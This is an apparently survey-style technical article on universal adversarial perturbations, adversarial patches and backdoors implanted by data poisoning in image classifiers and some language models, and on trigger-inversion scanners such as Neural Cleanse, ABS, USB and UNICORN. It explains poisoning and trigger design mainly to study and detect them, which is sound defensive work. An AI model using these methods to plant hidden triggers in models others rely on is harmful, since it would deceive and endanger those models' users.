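# Universal Adversarial Perturbations and Backdoor Triggers

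## What universal perturbations and backdoor triggers are

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern of pixel changes that makes an image classifier mislabel most images it is added to. A backdoor trigger has much the same effect, but it works because somebody tampered with the classifier first. Someone who suspects a hidden trigger in a model that others trained has to search for a pattern that makes the model assign most images to one class, but classifiers that nobody has tampered with can have such patterns too.

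### Image classifiers

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list of classes. The input is a list of numbers, three per pixel for a colour image, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers. The function computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score. During training, a program adjusts the constants in this computation, called weights, step by step until the function's labels for a large set of example images match the correct ones as closely as possible. The developer then measures accuracy on images held back from training. Much of the research uses three public collections: MNIST (handwritten digits, ten classes), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour pictures, ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs, a thousand classes).

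A classifier's accuracy on held-out images is a poor guide to its accuracy on images that someone has deliberately altered. An adversarial example is an image with a slight, calculated alteration that makes the classifier mislabel it. The attacker usually calculates the alteration for one image and has to calculate a new one for the next.

### One pattern for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one alteration can serve for nearly all images. Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x. A pattern v is a universal perturbation if it meets two conditions:

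- f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for a share of at least 1 − δ of all images x
- ‖v‖ ≤ ξ

Here δ is the share of failures that the attacker will tolerate, and ξ is a limit on the size of the pattern. Researchers use three measures of size, called norms. The L0 norm, as this literature uses it, counts the pixels that changed. The L2 norm measures the total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every number. The L∞ norm is the largest change in any single number.

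A search for the "smallest" pattern has to specify a norm, because these norms can rank the same two patterns in opposite orders. In a 224 by 224 color picture with values from 0 to 255, a pattern that shifts every value by 10 has an L∞ norm of 10 and an L2 norm of about 3,900, but it changes all 50,176 pixels. A 20 by 20 sticker that turns black to white changes only 400 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, but its L∞ norm is 255 and its L2 norm is about 8,800.

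The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues starts with an empty pattern and goes through a set of images one at a time. If adding the current pattern to an image doesn't change its label, the algorithm computes the smallest further change that would move the image across the decision boundary, where the label changes. It adds this change to the pattern, then cuts the pattern back to the permitted size. It repeats the pass through the set until the pattern changes the labels of enough images.

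Patterns computed from 10,000 training images with an L∞ limit of 10 changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which the algorithm had not used. The rate depended on which of six networks was attacked. A pattern computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of the labels. On one network, a universal perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000 changed 85% of labels, while random patterns of the same norm changed 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed the difference to the decision boundaries, which tend to face similar directions near very different images, so one perturbation crosses many of them. The patterns also partly transfer between networks, and one computed on VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five.

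For the perturbations described so far, any wrong label counts as a success. The patterns pushed most images into a handful of classes, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called dominant labels, although the algorithm wasn't designed to favor any class. A targeted universal perturbation sends most images to one class t that the attacker has chosen. Sarkar and Mahbub (2017), in *UPSET and ANGRI*, trained a network to produce such patterns. A few months later, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, claimed the first effective ones on ImageNet.

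Targeted universal perturbations turned out to be easy to make. *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019) changed the original algorithm so that each step pushes images toward the target class. On CIFAR-10, patterns with an L2 norm 5% of an average image's caused more than 80% of test images to be classified as the target class, including the tenth that already belonged to it. On ImageNet, across three target classes and three networks, patterns at 8% reached between 59% and 91%, compared with less than 1% for random patterns. Hirano and Takemoto, like Poursaeed and colleagues, remarked that the patterns look like objects of the target class.

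An attacker who does not mind being noticed can drop the limit on how much each pixel changes. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) computed a small, gaudy picture that replaces part of the image. They optimised it by pasting it onto many training images at random positions, sizes and angles and adjusting it to raise the average log-probability of the target class. They printed one such patch, aimed at the class "toaster", and laid it on a table beside a banana. The network VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence without the patch and "toaster" with 99% confidence with it. A picture of a real toaster, used as a control, worked much less well. An adversarial patch is a universal, targeted attack that changes few pixels (a small L0 norm) but changes them a lot (a large L∞ norm), and it requires no access to the model's training.

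### Backdoors and BadNets

A backdoor does need such access, or at least access to the weights. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a user who pays someone else to train a classifier or downloads a finished one. The user tests the model on her own images and rejects it if its accuracy is low. A malicious trainer therefore needs the model to be accurate on ordinary images but to assign the trainer's chosen label to images with a secret mark, called the trigger.

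Gu and colleagues achieved both aims by poisoning, which means changing part of the training data so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker wants. The attacker copies a random selection of training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, labels them with the target class and trains on the enlarged set. The attacker does not change the network architecture the user specified.

Their first trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of an MNIST digit, a spot that is dark in all the clean images. They tried all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. The error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's, and at most 0.09% of the digits with the trigger failed to get the attacker's label. In a variant where the trigger caused each digit to be labeled as the next one up, some filters in the network's first layer had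 learned to detect the trigger.

The attack was less successful on traffic signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, and the network was trained to classify stop signs carrying one of them as speed-limit signs. It did so for 90% to 94% of them. Average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three points of the 90.0% achieved by a network trained without the backdoor. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on real speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user might have noticed by checking each class separately. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

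The usual measure for such results is the attack success rate, the share of inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger. Some triggers work on every class, while others, like those on the stop signs, work on only one victim class. For these, the rate is calculated only over inputs from the victim class.

Poisoning also includes attacks that don't plant a backdoor. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that older poisoning attacks aimed to lower a model's overall accuracy, which any test reveals, whereas a backdoor stays dormant until the trigger appears. Not every backdoor comes from poisoned data, since an attacker can also corrupt the training software or edit the weights of a finished model.

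### The condition that both satisfy

Leave out the history of the model, and a targeted universal perturbation, an adversarial patch and a trigger that works on all classes meet the same condition. There is a fixed transformation g of the input and a class t such that

f(g(x)) = t for most x.

For a universal perturbation, g(x) = x + v. For a patch or a stamped trigger, g(x) = (1 − m)·x + m·p, where p is the pattern and m is a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A value of 0 keeps the original pixel, 1 replaces it, and values in between blend the two. The transformation can also be a colour filter or a slight warping of the picture, which applies the same rule to every image but changes the pixels differently in each.

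*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of a backdoor on this condition, applied to a victim class, with all classes as a special case. It also requires that the model be accurate on clean inputs and that a person still give g(x) the label of x. This second requirement is weaker than invisibility, since anyone can see that a man has put on black-framed glasses and still recognise him. The definition leaves out how the model came to respond to g, so Tao and colleagues can describe natural backdoors in models that nobody poisoned.

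### What sets them apart

In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) restore the origin of the weakness to the definition. They count a pattern as a genuine backdoor trigger only if a clean model does not respond to it. In symbols, the tampered model f* satisfies f*(g(x)) = t for most x, while for a clean model f the probability that f(g(x)) = t stays small.

The traffic-sign experiment illustrates this condition. In one version of the attack, the yellow square was meant to make the network output a random wrong label. On the clean network, the square lowered average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, so a sticker does some harm even without a backdoor. On the poisoned network, it lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 1.3%. This comparison requires both networks, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model usually has no clean version of it to test.

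Implanted triggers and universal perturbations also differ in who can know the pattern. The attacker chooses an implanted trigger before training and keeps it secret. Gao and colleagues stress that the choice is arbitrary, so the trigger could be a flower or a bomb. A universal perturbation depends on the model, and anyone who has the model and some images can compute it. Gao and colleagues call it a "ghost" backdoor that exists even in a clean model.

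They also report that triggers usually succeed more often than universal perturbations, especially in targeted attacks. The figures only partly support this. A single-pixel trigger on MNIST succeeded more than 99% of the time, far beyond what would be possible on a clean model. But Hirano and Takemoto's universal perturbations came close to 100% on CIFAR-10 once they exceeded 10% of the image norm, and reached 91% on one ImageNet class, about the same as the traffic-sign triggers. Success rates are hard to interpret without the size of the pattern.

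| | Targeted universal perturbation | Adversarial patch | Implanted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the weakness | Ordinary training | Ordinary training | Tampering with data, training or weights |
| Choice of pattern | Optimisation against the model | Optimisation against the model | The attacker's free choice, as a rule |
| Who can know the pattern | Anyone with the model and some images | Anyone with the model and some images | The attacker, unless someone reconstructs it |
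| Usual size | Small L2 or L∞ norm, across the whole image | Small area, large change | Anything from one pixel to a filter over the whole image |
| Visibility | Nearly invisible | Conspicuous | Either |
| Effect on a clean model | Strong | Strong | Little or none |

The last column describes the textbook case, but some attacks differ from it. In the "Trojan Attack" of Liu and colleagues, the attacker designs the trigger to excite particular neurons of an existing model, then retrains the model on it. Other attackers use a universal perturbation as their trigger. Such a pattern already works to some degree before the attacker tampers with the model, and Wang and Zhao consider it debatable whether some of these attacks are backdoor attacks at all.

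*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which introduced one of the first methods for finding a backdoor in a trained model, distinguishes backdoors from adversarial attacks on the grounds that an adversarial attack makes an "image-specific modification" that has no effect on other images. This is true of ordinary adversarial examples but not of universal perturbations and patches, both of which were in print by the end of 2017. *BadNets* mentions universal perturbations and classes them with "bugs in non-malicious models". Later work made use of the resemblance between universal perturbations and backdoor triggers. For example, *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) uses universal perturbations to detect backdoors.

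The second difference that Wang and colleagues named does hold. Someone has to put a backdoor into a model, while an adversarial attack can succeed on an unmodified one. But the defender they had in mind has only the finished model and a set of correctly labelled images, with no record of how the model was made.

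## How trigger inversion searches a model for a hidden backdoor

A defender who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know what the trigger looks like or which class it leads to. Trigger inversion tries to compute both from the model. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign nearly all images to that class. A class that needs a much smaller pattern than the others is suspect. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, established this procedure, and most later scanners keep its overall method and change one part.

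### One search per class

Neural Cleanse describes a trigger with two arrays, a mask m and a pattern Δ, and stamps it on an image x with the formula

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

This is the patch formula from the previous section, with Δ in place of p. The mask applies the same number to all colour channels of a pixel. Earlier attackers used only masks of zeros and ones. Wang and colleagues allowed values in between because the optimiser has to change the mask in small steps.

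For a class t, the program looks for the m and Δ that minimise

loss(t, f(x')) + λ·‖m‖₁

over a set of clean images. Here f stands for the model's class probabilities, and the loss is cross-entropy, a common measure of error in training. It is large when the model gives class t a low probability on the stamped image and close to zero when the probability is high. The second term contains the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its entries. If the mask consists of zeros and ones, this sum is the number of pixels covered, so a 4 by 4 square has size 16.

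The program keeps the model's weights fixed during the search and adjusts only the stamp. At each step it computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to m and Δ increases the total fastest, and changes them slightly in the opposite direction.

The weight λ sets how heavily the search penalizes large patterns. Raising it produces smaller patterns that fail more often. Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during the run to keep the success rate above 99%, so the mask shrinks only while the pattern still works. Wang and colleagues found that detection did not depend much on the exact threshold.

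Each run produces a targeted universal perturbation. Neural Cleanse minimizes the perturbation's size for a fixed success rate, whereas Hirano and Takemoto fixed the size and maximized the success rate. It also measures size by the area covered instead of by the L2 norm. The objective is the same whether or not the model is infected, although Wang and colleagues treat universal perturbations as a different threat because work on them attacks uninfected models. Ten runs on a clean ten-class model will normally produce ten patterns that work, so a working pattern is no evidence of a backdoor, and the diagnosis depends entirely on the patterns' sizes.

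Let δ(t) be the size of the smallest change that sends all images to class t. If an attacker has implanted a working trigger of size |T| for that class, then δ(t) ≤ |T|, because the trigger is itself one such change. Neural Cleanse also assumes that |T| is much smaller than δ(i) for every other class i, which only experiments can support. The search must also come close to the true minimum, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

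### The outlier test

The runs produce one mask size per class, and the program then has to decide whether the smallest is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse takes the median of the sizes, computes how far each size lies from it, and takes the median of these distances, which statisticians call the median absolute deviation. The anomaly index of a class with size s is

index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

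For normally distributed values, the median absolute deviation is about 0.67 standard deviations, so multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. An index of 2 therefore means that a pattern's size is two standard deviations from the median. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median. It ignores unusually large patterns because they only show that a class is hard to reach.

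Suppose a model has ten classes and the search returns masks of these (invented) sizes:

12, 60, 75, 82, 90, 98, 104, 113, 121, 140

The median mask size is 94, halfway between 90 and 98. The distances from it are 4, 4, 10, 12, 19, 19, 27, 34, 46 and 82, and their median is 19. The class with a mask size of 12 has an index of 82 / (1.4826 × 19) = 2.91, so the scanner reports a backdoor leading to that class. The class with the next smallest mask, at 60, has an index of 1.21. In this model, a class would need a mask smaller than about 38 to be flagged.

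Medians work well here because one extreme value barely changes them. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the class at 12 would score only 2.2, because its low value pulls the mean down and increases the standard deviation.

### Results on infected and clean models

Wang and colleagues implanted backdoors in four networks using Gu and colleagues' method. One network classified MNIST digits, one classified 43 kinds of German traffic sign (the GTSRB collection), and two recognised faces (1,283 people in YouTube Face and 65 in PubFig). The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, covering roughly 1% of the image, and it succeeded at least 97% of the time. They also used two face recognition models, with 2,622 classes each, that the inventors of the Trojan Attack had already infected. The trigger was a square in Trojan Square and text with a symbol in Trojan Watermark,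 and it covered 7% of the image in both.

All six infected models had an anomaly index above 3, and all their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The result held when the search used only half of the test images instead of the training set. The sample is very small, however, and includes only five clean networks because the two Trojan Attack models share one clean original.

The test was less precise about which class was infected. In four of the six models, it flagged only the infected class, but it also flagged one uninfected class on Trojan Square and 23 on YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues did not consider this a practical problem, because the extra classes really were easier to reach than the rest, and repairing them along with the infected one reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

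The 23 are less surprising given how many classes the test examined. Wang and colleagues interpret an index above 2 as a probability of more than 95% that the class is an outlier. But about 2.3% of the values in a normal distribution lie more than two standard deviations below the middle by chance, or about 29 of the 1,282 uninfected classes. The threshold is reasonable for ten classes but too lax for a thousand. Chance can't be the full explanation, though, because the clean YouTube Face network had no class above 2. Either the sizes did not follow a normal distribution, or the poisoning also altered classes that it did not target. One network of each kind is not enough to determine which.

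### What the search recovers

A scanner of this kind also returns a picture of the supposed trigger. Wang and colleagues knew the attacker's trigger in these six cases, so they could compare the two. They also identified the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to each trigger, then divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one.

| Model | Size of implanted trigger | Size of recovered trigger | Recovered as share of implanted | Overlap of neurons |
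|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.00 | 75% | 0.81 |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.71 | 92% | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 91% | 0.58 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.11 | 30% | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% | 0.12 |

In the first four models, the recovered trigger appeared in the right corner and looked roughly like the original, with some pixels missing and some in the wrong colour. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the differences. The network may not have learned the exact shape and colour of the square, so the most effective pattern differs a little from the one in the training data. The penalty on size also removes every pixel the backdoor doesn't need, which on PubFig was 70% of the square.

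In the two Trojan Attack models, the recovered pattern appeared in a different place from the original trigger, did not resemble it and activated mostly different neurons. Wang and colleagues think the attack, which targets a few chosen neurons, also affected others, so a wide range of patterns could cause the misclassification, and the search returned the smallest.

Differences between the recovered trigger and the attacker's can affect repair. In the Trojan Square model, Wang and colleagues switched off the 30% of neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger. This cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time. On GTSRB the same operation disabled both. They also briefly retrained each network on clean images, adding the recovered trigger to some while keeping the correct labels. In the first four models this reduced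 the success rate of the attacker's trigger to between 0.14% and 6.70%, whereas retraining on clean images alone left it above 93%. The recovered trigger had evidently activated the same mechanism as the real one. The Trojan Attack models lost most of their backdoor even when retrained on clean images alone, so their successful repair is little evidence that the recovered trigger did the same there.

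A recovered trigger is therefore the smallest pattern the program could find that works for that class. It may be a trimmed copy of the attacker's trigger or a pattern the attacker never thought of. Its success rate doesn't help distinguish these cases, because the program selected it for success. All six recovered triggers worked at least 97.5% of the time, including the two that looked nothing like the originals.

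*Isolate Trigger (2025)* explains that, for some years, finding the infected class had priority over reconstructing the trigger exactly. Once a defender knew the class, retraining with random images in place of the trigger was enough to bring the attack success rate below 30%. The paper argues that exact reconstruction has become important again because some newer attacks hide the trigger among features of the source image, and an imprecise search tends to return those features instead.

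### Where the assumptions fail

Neural Cleanse relies on most classes being uninfected, since otherwise the median mask size would reflect infected classes. When Wang and colleagues gave several traffic-sign classes a trigger each, the outlier test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes were infected. The limit was 3 of 10 classes on MNIST, 24 of 65 on PubFig and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face. The search itself still worked on the traffic signs. Every infected class had a smaller mask than every uninfected one, so a person looking at the list of sizes might have noticed two groups even when the outlier test flagged nothing.

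The trigger also has to be small compared with the patterns for clean classes. On the 32-by-32-pixel traffic signs, white squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels could not be distinguished from the clean patterns. The limit was 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face, where clean classes needed larger patterns.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, measured a much lower limit when they tested Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 network. It detected every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image and none whose trigger covered more than 6%. For triggers of 6%, the detection rate was around 67% with all 50,000 training images but 20% with one image per class. Researchers don't always tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, and the networks differed, so the lower limit may be too pessimistic. But the effect of the number of images matters for anyone who downloads a model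 because, as Liu and colleagues point out, many published models come with only one sample per class.

They also found that the search could settle on the wrong pattern. They had trained a network to classify anything with a yellow rectangle as an airplane. The result of the search depended on its random starting point. For the class "airplane", 60% of runs produced something like the rectangle, and 40% produced a shape that was probably a wing, which is a legitimate feature for recognizing airplanes. A run for the class "deer" produced what looked like an antler. The rectangle and the wing are both local minima, where every small change raises the total, and gradient descent stops at whichever it reaches.

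Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger works on inputs from every class. If it works on only one victim class, the program has to search every pair of victim and target, which for 43 classes means 1,806 runs instead of 43. Wang and colleagues tried this on MNIST with one infected pair and found the pair. Several triggers for the same class are a smaller problem, although one search finds only one of them. When Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for a single traffic-sign class, three rounds of search and repair brought every trigger's success rate below 5%.

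The most restrictive assumption comes from the stamping formula, which treats the trigger as a fixed pattern in fixed pixels. No choice of m and Δ can exactly reproduce a colour filter or a warped image, although a fixed pattern may still set off the same backdoor.

### Looking inside the network first

Liu and colleagues, several of whom had earlier devised the Trojan Attack, designed ABS (artificial brain stimulation) to guide the search by testing neurons inside the model. The program takes an ordinary image, sets one neuron's output to a series of artificial values, and records how the class scores change. Most neurons affect the scores in ways that depend on the image. If a neuron strongly raises the score of one class whatever the image shows, a backdoor may rely on it.

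The candidate neuron might also be a healthy one that detects a strong feature of the suspected class, such as a wing. ABS therefore runs trigger inversion, using the neuron to guide the optimiser. It reports a backdoor if it finds a pattern or a simple image filter that consistently makes the model classify images of other classes as the suspected one.

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, far more than were used to test Neural Cleanse. With one image per class, it detected more than 90% of the backdoors in most settings. But ABS assumes that exciting a single neuron is enough to raise the target class's score, so it could miss a backdoor that depends on several neurons acting together. It could stimulate groups of neurons instead, but the number of possible groups is enormous.

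### Searching without a mask

*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) identified a weakness in the product of the mask and the pattern, m·Δ. Where the mask is close to 0, changing the pattern has almost no effect on x', so the optimiser gets little information about which colour would help there. Whether raising the mask at a pixel helps also depends on the pattern's current colour at that pixel. Each array has to be nearly right before the gradient can improve the other, so the search easily gets stuck.

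The typical symptom is a mask full of small values. Tao and colleagues used Neural Cleanse on a clean CIFAR-10 network to find a pattern that would make it classify planes as dogs. The resulting pattern changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels, most of them faintly, and succeeded on 66% of test images. The faint changes were necessary, since the success rate dropped quickly once fewer than about 150 pixels remained.

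Their own method replaces the mask with two variables per pixel, one that can only brighten it and one that can only darken it. Each variable passes through the function ½(tanh(b) + 1), an S-shaped curve that is almost flat near 0 for low values of b and near 1 for high ones. The program adds the brightening, subtracts the darkening and penalises the sum of all the changes. The flat stretches make it easy for a pixel to stay at "no change" or "full change", and the slope between them lets the optimiser reverse a bad choice. A single curve running from full darkening to full brightening would not work, because it is steepest at the point of no change and the optimiser could not keep a pixel there. For the planes and dogs, the new search found a 39-pixel trigger that succeeded on 83% of test images.

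The gap was wider on ImageNet. Over eight pairs of classes, the new method changed 32 to 61 times fewer pixels than Neural Cleanse, and its patterns worked on an average of 62% of unseen images, compared with 42% for Neural Cleanse. It changed 822 of about 50,000 pixels to make the model classify loggerhead turtles as kangaroos. Tao and colleagues also tried a universal perturbation that could change each value by at most 8/255. It changed almost every pixel and succeeded at most 14% of the time. They computed all these patterns from 50 images, so the figures do not show how well universal perturbations work with more data.

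Better optimisation alone can reveal a backdoor that an earlier search missed. Tao and colleagues scanned four published models with WaNet backdoors, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices of 1.03 to 1.74, all below the detection threshold, while their better-optimised search gave 2.25 to 3.15, all above it. No fixed pattern can reproduce the warp, but the models had apparently also learned to respond to simpler features, such as curly lines, which the new search found.

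These four models were all backdoored, so the indices don't show whether the stronger search also pushes clean models over the threshold. In a test on 300 models from a public competition, some of them clean, replacing the optimiser in an existing scanner raised its accuracy by only 2 percentage points, from close to 90%. The turtle and the plane came from clean networks. An optimiser that finds smaller triggers in infected models also finds smaller patterns in clean ones, so an absolute size such as "822 pixels" is hard to interpret without other classes or models to compare it with.

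### Triggers that are not patterns of pixels

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, changed the stamping formula so that it also covers filters and warps:

x' = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·Δ)

The function φ translates the image into another description, the program stamps the trigger onto that description, and φ⁻¹ translates the result back into pixels. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula reduces to that of Neural Cleanse. The defender doesn't know which description the attacker used, so UNICORN uses two neural networks for φ and φ⁻¹ and optimises them together with the mask and the pattern.

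A search with that much freedom can find many transformations that lead to the target class but have nothing to do with the backdoor, so four constraints are used to prevent this. Translating an image into the new description and back must return nearly the same image, the mask may cover only a tenth of the new description, and the stamped image must remain similar to the original by a standard measure of visual likeness. The fourth constraint applies to the model's internal activations. According to UNICORN, the trigger in a backdoored network produces a specific signal in some of these activations, and this signal determines the class whatever the other activations are. The program therefore combines the supposed trigger signal from one image with the remaining activations from other images, and requires the model to still predict the target class. Removing this constraint lowered the average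 success rate of the recovered triggers from 94% to 65%.

UNICORN was tested on eight kinds of backdoor, using ten clean images per class. On one CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary patch backdoor, its recovered trigger succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 92.4% for Neural Cleanse. The rates were 99.95% and 61.9% for WaNet, and 99.3% and 55.8% for a backdoor triggered by reducing the number of colour levels in the image. These numbers measure how well the search reproduces the effect of a known backdoor. Telling infected models from clean ones is a separate task, and a more flexible formula makes it harder in one respect, because it also gives the search more ways to make a clean model predict a chosen class.

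### Methods of 2025 and 2026

The main public trial of such scanners was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Competing teams received models and had to identify the ones with backdoors. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially once the models grew larger. The main alternative, which looks for statistical irregularities in the weights, was faster but much less effective on large networks. Inversion required a lot of computation, and a scanner built for images needed a lot of work to function on text.

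Recent methods differ mainly in the kind of model they search. Two of them search CLIP, which represents images and text as lists of numbers in a common space and can label an image by the description closest to it. *InverTune (2025)* keeps the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but optimises them in CLIP's common space. *CLIP-Inspector (2026)* drops the mask. For each class, it looks for a perturbation δ that makes the model assign unrelated, unlabelled images to that class while changing no pixel value by more than 4/255. It does this by maximising the average margin between the score of the class and that of the highest-scoring other class. This is a search for targeted universal perturbations, under a tighter limit than the 10/255 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed on ImageNet.

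Text poses a different problem because it consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), with no small steps between them. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs (2025)* searches through short token sequences and ranks them as possible triggers. Some words legitimately indicate a class, as "wonderful" indicates a positive review, so the method excludes some tokens outright and penalises sequences whose tokens are already associated with the target class. The same problem arose with the wing and the airplane, but here the objective includes a term to counter it. For models with many classes, the paper suggests replacing the fixed threshold with a probability that accounts for the number of classes, which would address the weakness behind the 29 expected flags on YouTube Face.

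Longer triggers remain difficult for most methods. *CSO-LLM (2026)* reports that several older methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in some settings but fell far behind the new method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". For image classifiers, the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning (2025)* reports that inversion works well on single triggers but has significant difficulty with backdoors that require a combination of them. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection infeasible for large language models because of the number of possible inputs.

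### Why gradient search finds implanted triggers

The trigger may be a small square anywhere in a large image, so it is not obvious why gradient descent can find it. *Gradient Shaping*, a study by Zhu, Tang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, looks for an explanation in the trigger's surroundings.

Gradient descent can find the triggers of common backdoors because these triggers are simple shapes and the networks respond to many variations of them. Zhu and colleagues observed that a backdoor often tolerates more noise on its trigger than the network's ordinary task tolerates on the features it uses. The loss therefore falls gradually across a wide region around the trigger, and the search can enter that region from many starting points and with fairly large steps. If a model responded only to one exact pattern, an almost correct pattern would do no better than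 a random one, and gradient descent would have no slope to follow.

They measured the width of the basin by taking an image that carries the trigger and changing only the pixels inside the trigger. The smallest change that makes the model stop returning the target class is that image's radius, and they call the average over many images the trigger effective radius. They computed it for ten types of backdoor attack on CIFAR-10. For each type, they also trained ten clean and ten backdoored models and measured how well Neural Cleanse separated the two groups. Backdoors with a larger radius were easier to detect, and the radius accounted for 60% of the variation in detection (r² = 0.60).

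The wide basin also helps explain the recovered triggers described above. If many variations of a white square set off the backdoor, a program that penalises size will choose one with fewer pixels than the attacker used. There is some evidence that a basin can be wide near the trigger but still hard to reach because the surface around it is rough. Tao and colleagues found that a simplified version of their objective worked for clean models, but that implanted triggers required the smoother version. They suspected that poisoned models have more complicated decision boundaries.

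Ten attacks are a small sample, and the correlation across them could have other causes. Zhu and colleagues also stress that a backdoor does not need a large radius to work. The width of the basin is a by-product of the usual ways of implanting triggers, so the detection rates of inversion methods on standard attacks may not hold against an attacker who implants triggers differently.

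## How poisoning changes a model's universal perturbations

A classifier has universal perturbations even without poisoning, but poisoning can make one of them smaller. The implanted trigger causes the classifier to assign images to the target class, so the smallest pattern that does this is no larger than the trigger.

Whether a trigger is smaller than an ordinary universal perturbation depends on the norm. A 4-by-4 white square changes far fewer pixels than are normally needed to push inputs into a clean class. But its L∞ norm can be 255, while universal perturbations of a clean ImageNet network need an L∞ norm of only about 10, so the trigger gives no reason to expect a smaller L∞ perturbation after poisoning.

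### The size of the perturbation

Xu and colleagues based Universal Soldier on the claim that backdoored models need smaller universal perturbations than clean ones. Their program, USB, computes a targeted universal perturbation for each class from 300 images, using a variant of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm. It then splits the perturbation into a mask and a pattern and refines both much as Neural Cleanse does, but adds a term that rewards visual similarity between the stamped image and the original. USB flags a class as backdoored if its refined pattern is abnormally small.

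The main difference from Neural Cleanse is that the search starts from a universal perturbation instead of random noise. Xu and colleagues observed that a search from random noise mostly adjusts the mask and barely changes the pattern. A universal perturbation already contains features that the model responds to, which leaves less to find during refinement. On one CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor to class 0, the refined pattern for that class had a size of 4.49, compared with an average of 53.76 for the other nine classes.

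The main experiments covered 240 models, of which 175 had a backdoor. The detailed results add up to 171 backdoors detected by USB and no false alarms on the 65 clean models, although the paper's conclusion gives 157 out of 160. Neural Cleanse detected 148, also with no false alarms. Most of the difference comes from an attack whose trigger changes from image to image, where USB found all 15 backdoors and Neural Cleanse found none. For ordinary patch triggers, USB found 142 of 145 backdoors and Neural Cleanse found 137. None of the ImageNet models was clean, so the experiments measured false alarms only on CIFAR-10.

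Xu and colleagues also tested MNIST and traffic-sign models. The next table gives the average size of the recovered patterns for clean models and for models with a 2 by 2 trigger. For the models with a trigger, the average is for the target class. The ratios are calculated from these averages.

| Dataset and network | Neural Cleanse: clean | Neural Cleanse: backdoored | Ratio | USB: clean | USB: backdoored | Ratio |
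|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.50 | 6.37 | 14.4 | 44.23 | 9.22 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.59 | 8.72 | 5.9 | 48.99 | 9.83 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 40.78 | 5.43 | 7.5 | 47.53 | 3.50 | 13.6 |
| GTSRB | 181.17 | 13.36 | 13.6 | 39.80 | 10.86 | 3.7 |

The patterns are much smaller for backdoored models in every row, whichever program computed them. But these are the sizes after refinement, so they don't directly show how much smaller the universal perturbations themselves were. The gap also depends on which program searches for the patterns. On the clean traffic-sign models, USB found patterns less than a quarter as large as those of Neural Cleanse, while on the backdoored ones its patterns were only slightly smaller. So part of the gap that Neural Cleanse measured there arose because it missed the small patterns that clean models have. VGG-16 is an exception, since the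 gap on that network was wider with USB than with Neural Cleanse.

USB did worst on traffic signs (GTSRB), where it missed 5 of 30 backdoored models and Neural Cleanse missed none. Each method raised a false alarm on 3 of 15 clean models. Xu and colleagues blame the missed backdoors partly on the small number of images, 300 across 43 classes, or about seven per class. They also concede that GTSRB and larger datasets may contain class features so strong that they yield perturbations about as small as a trigger, a problem that more images would not solve.

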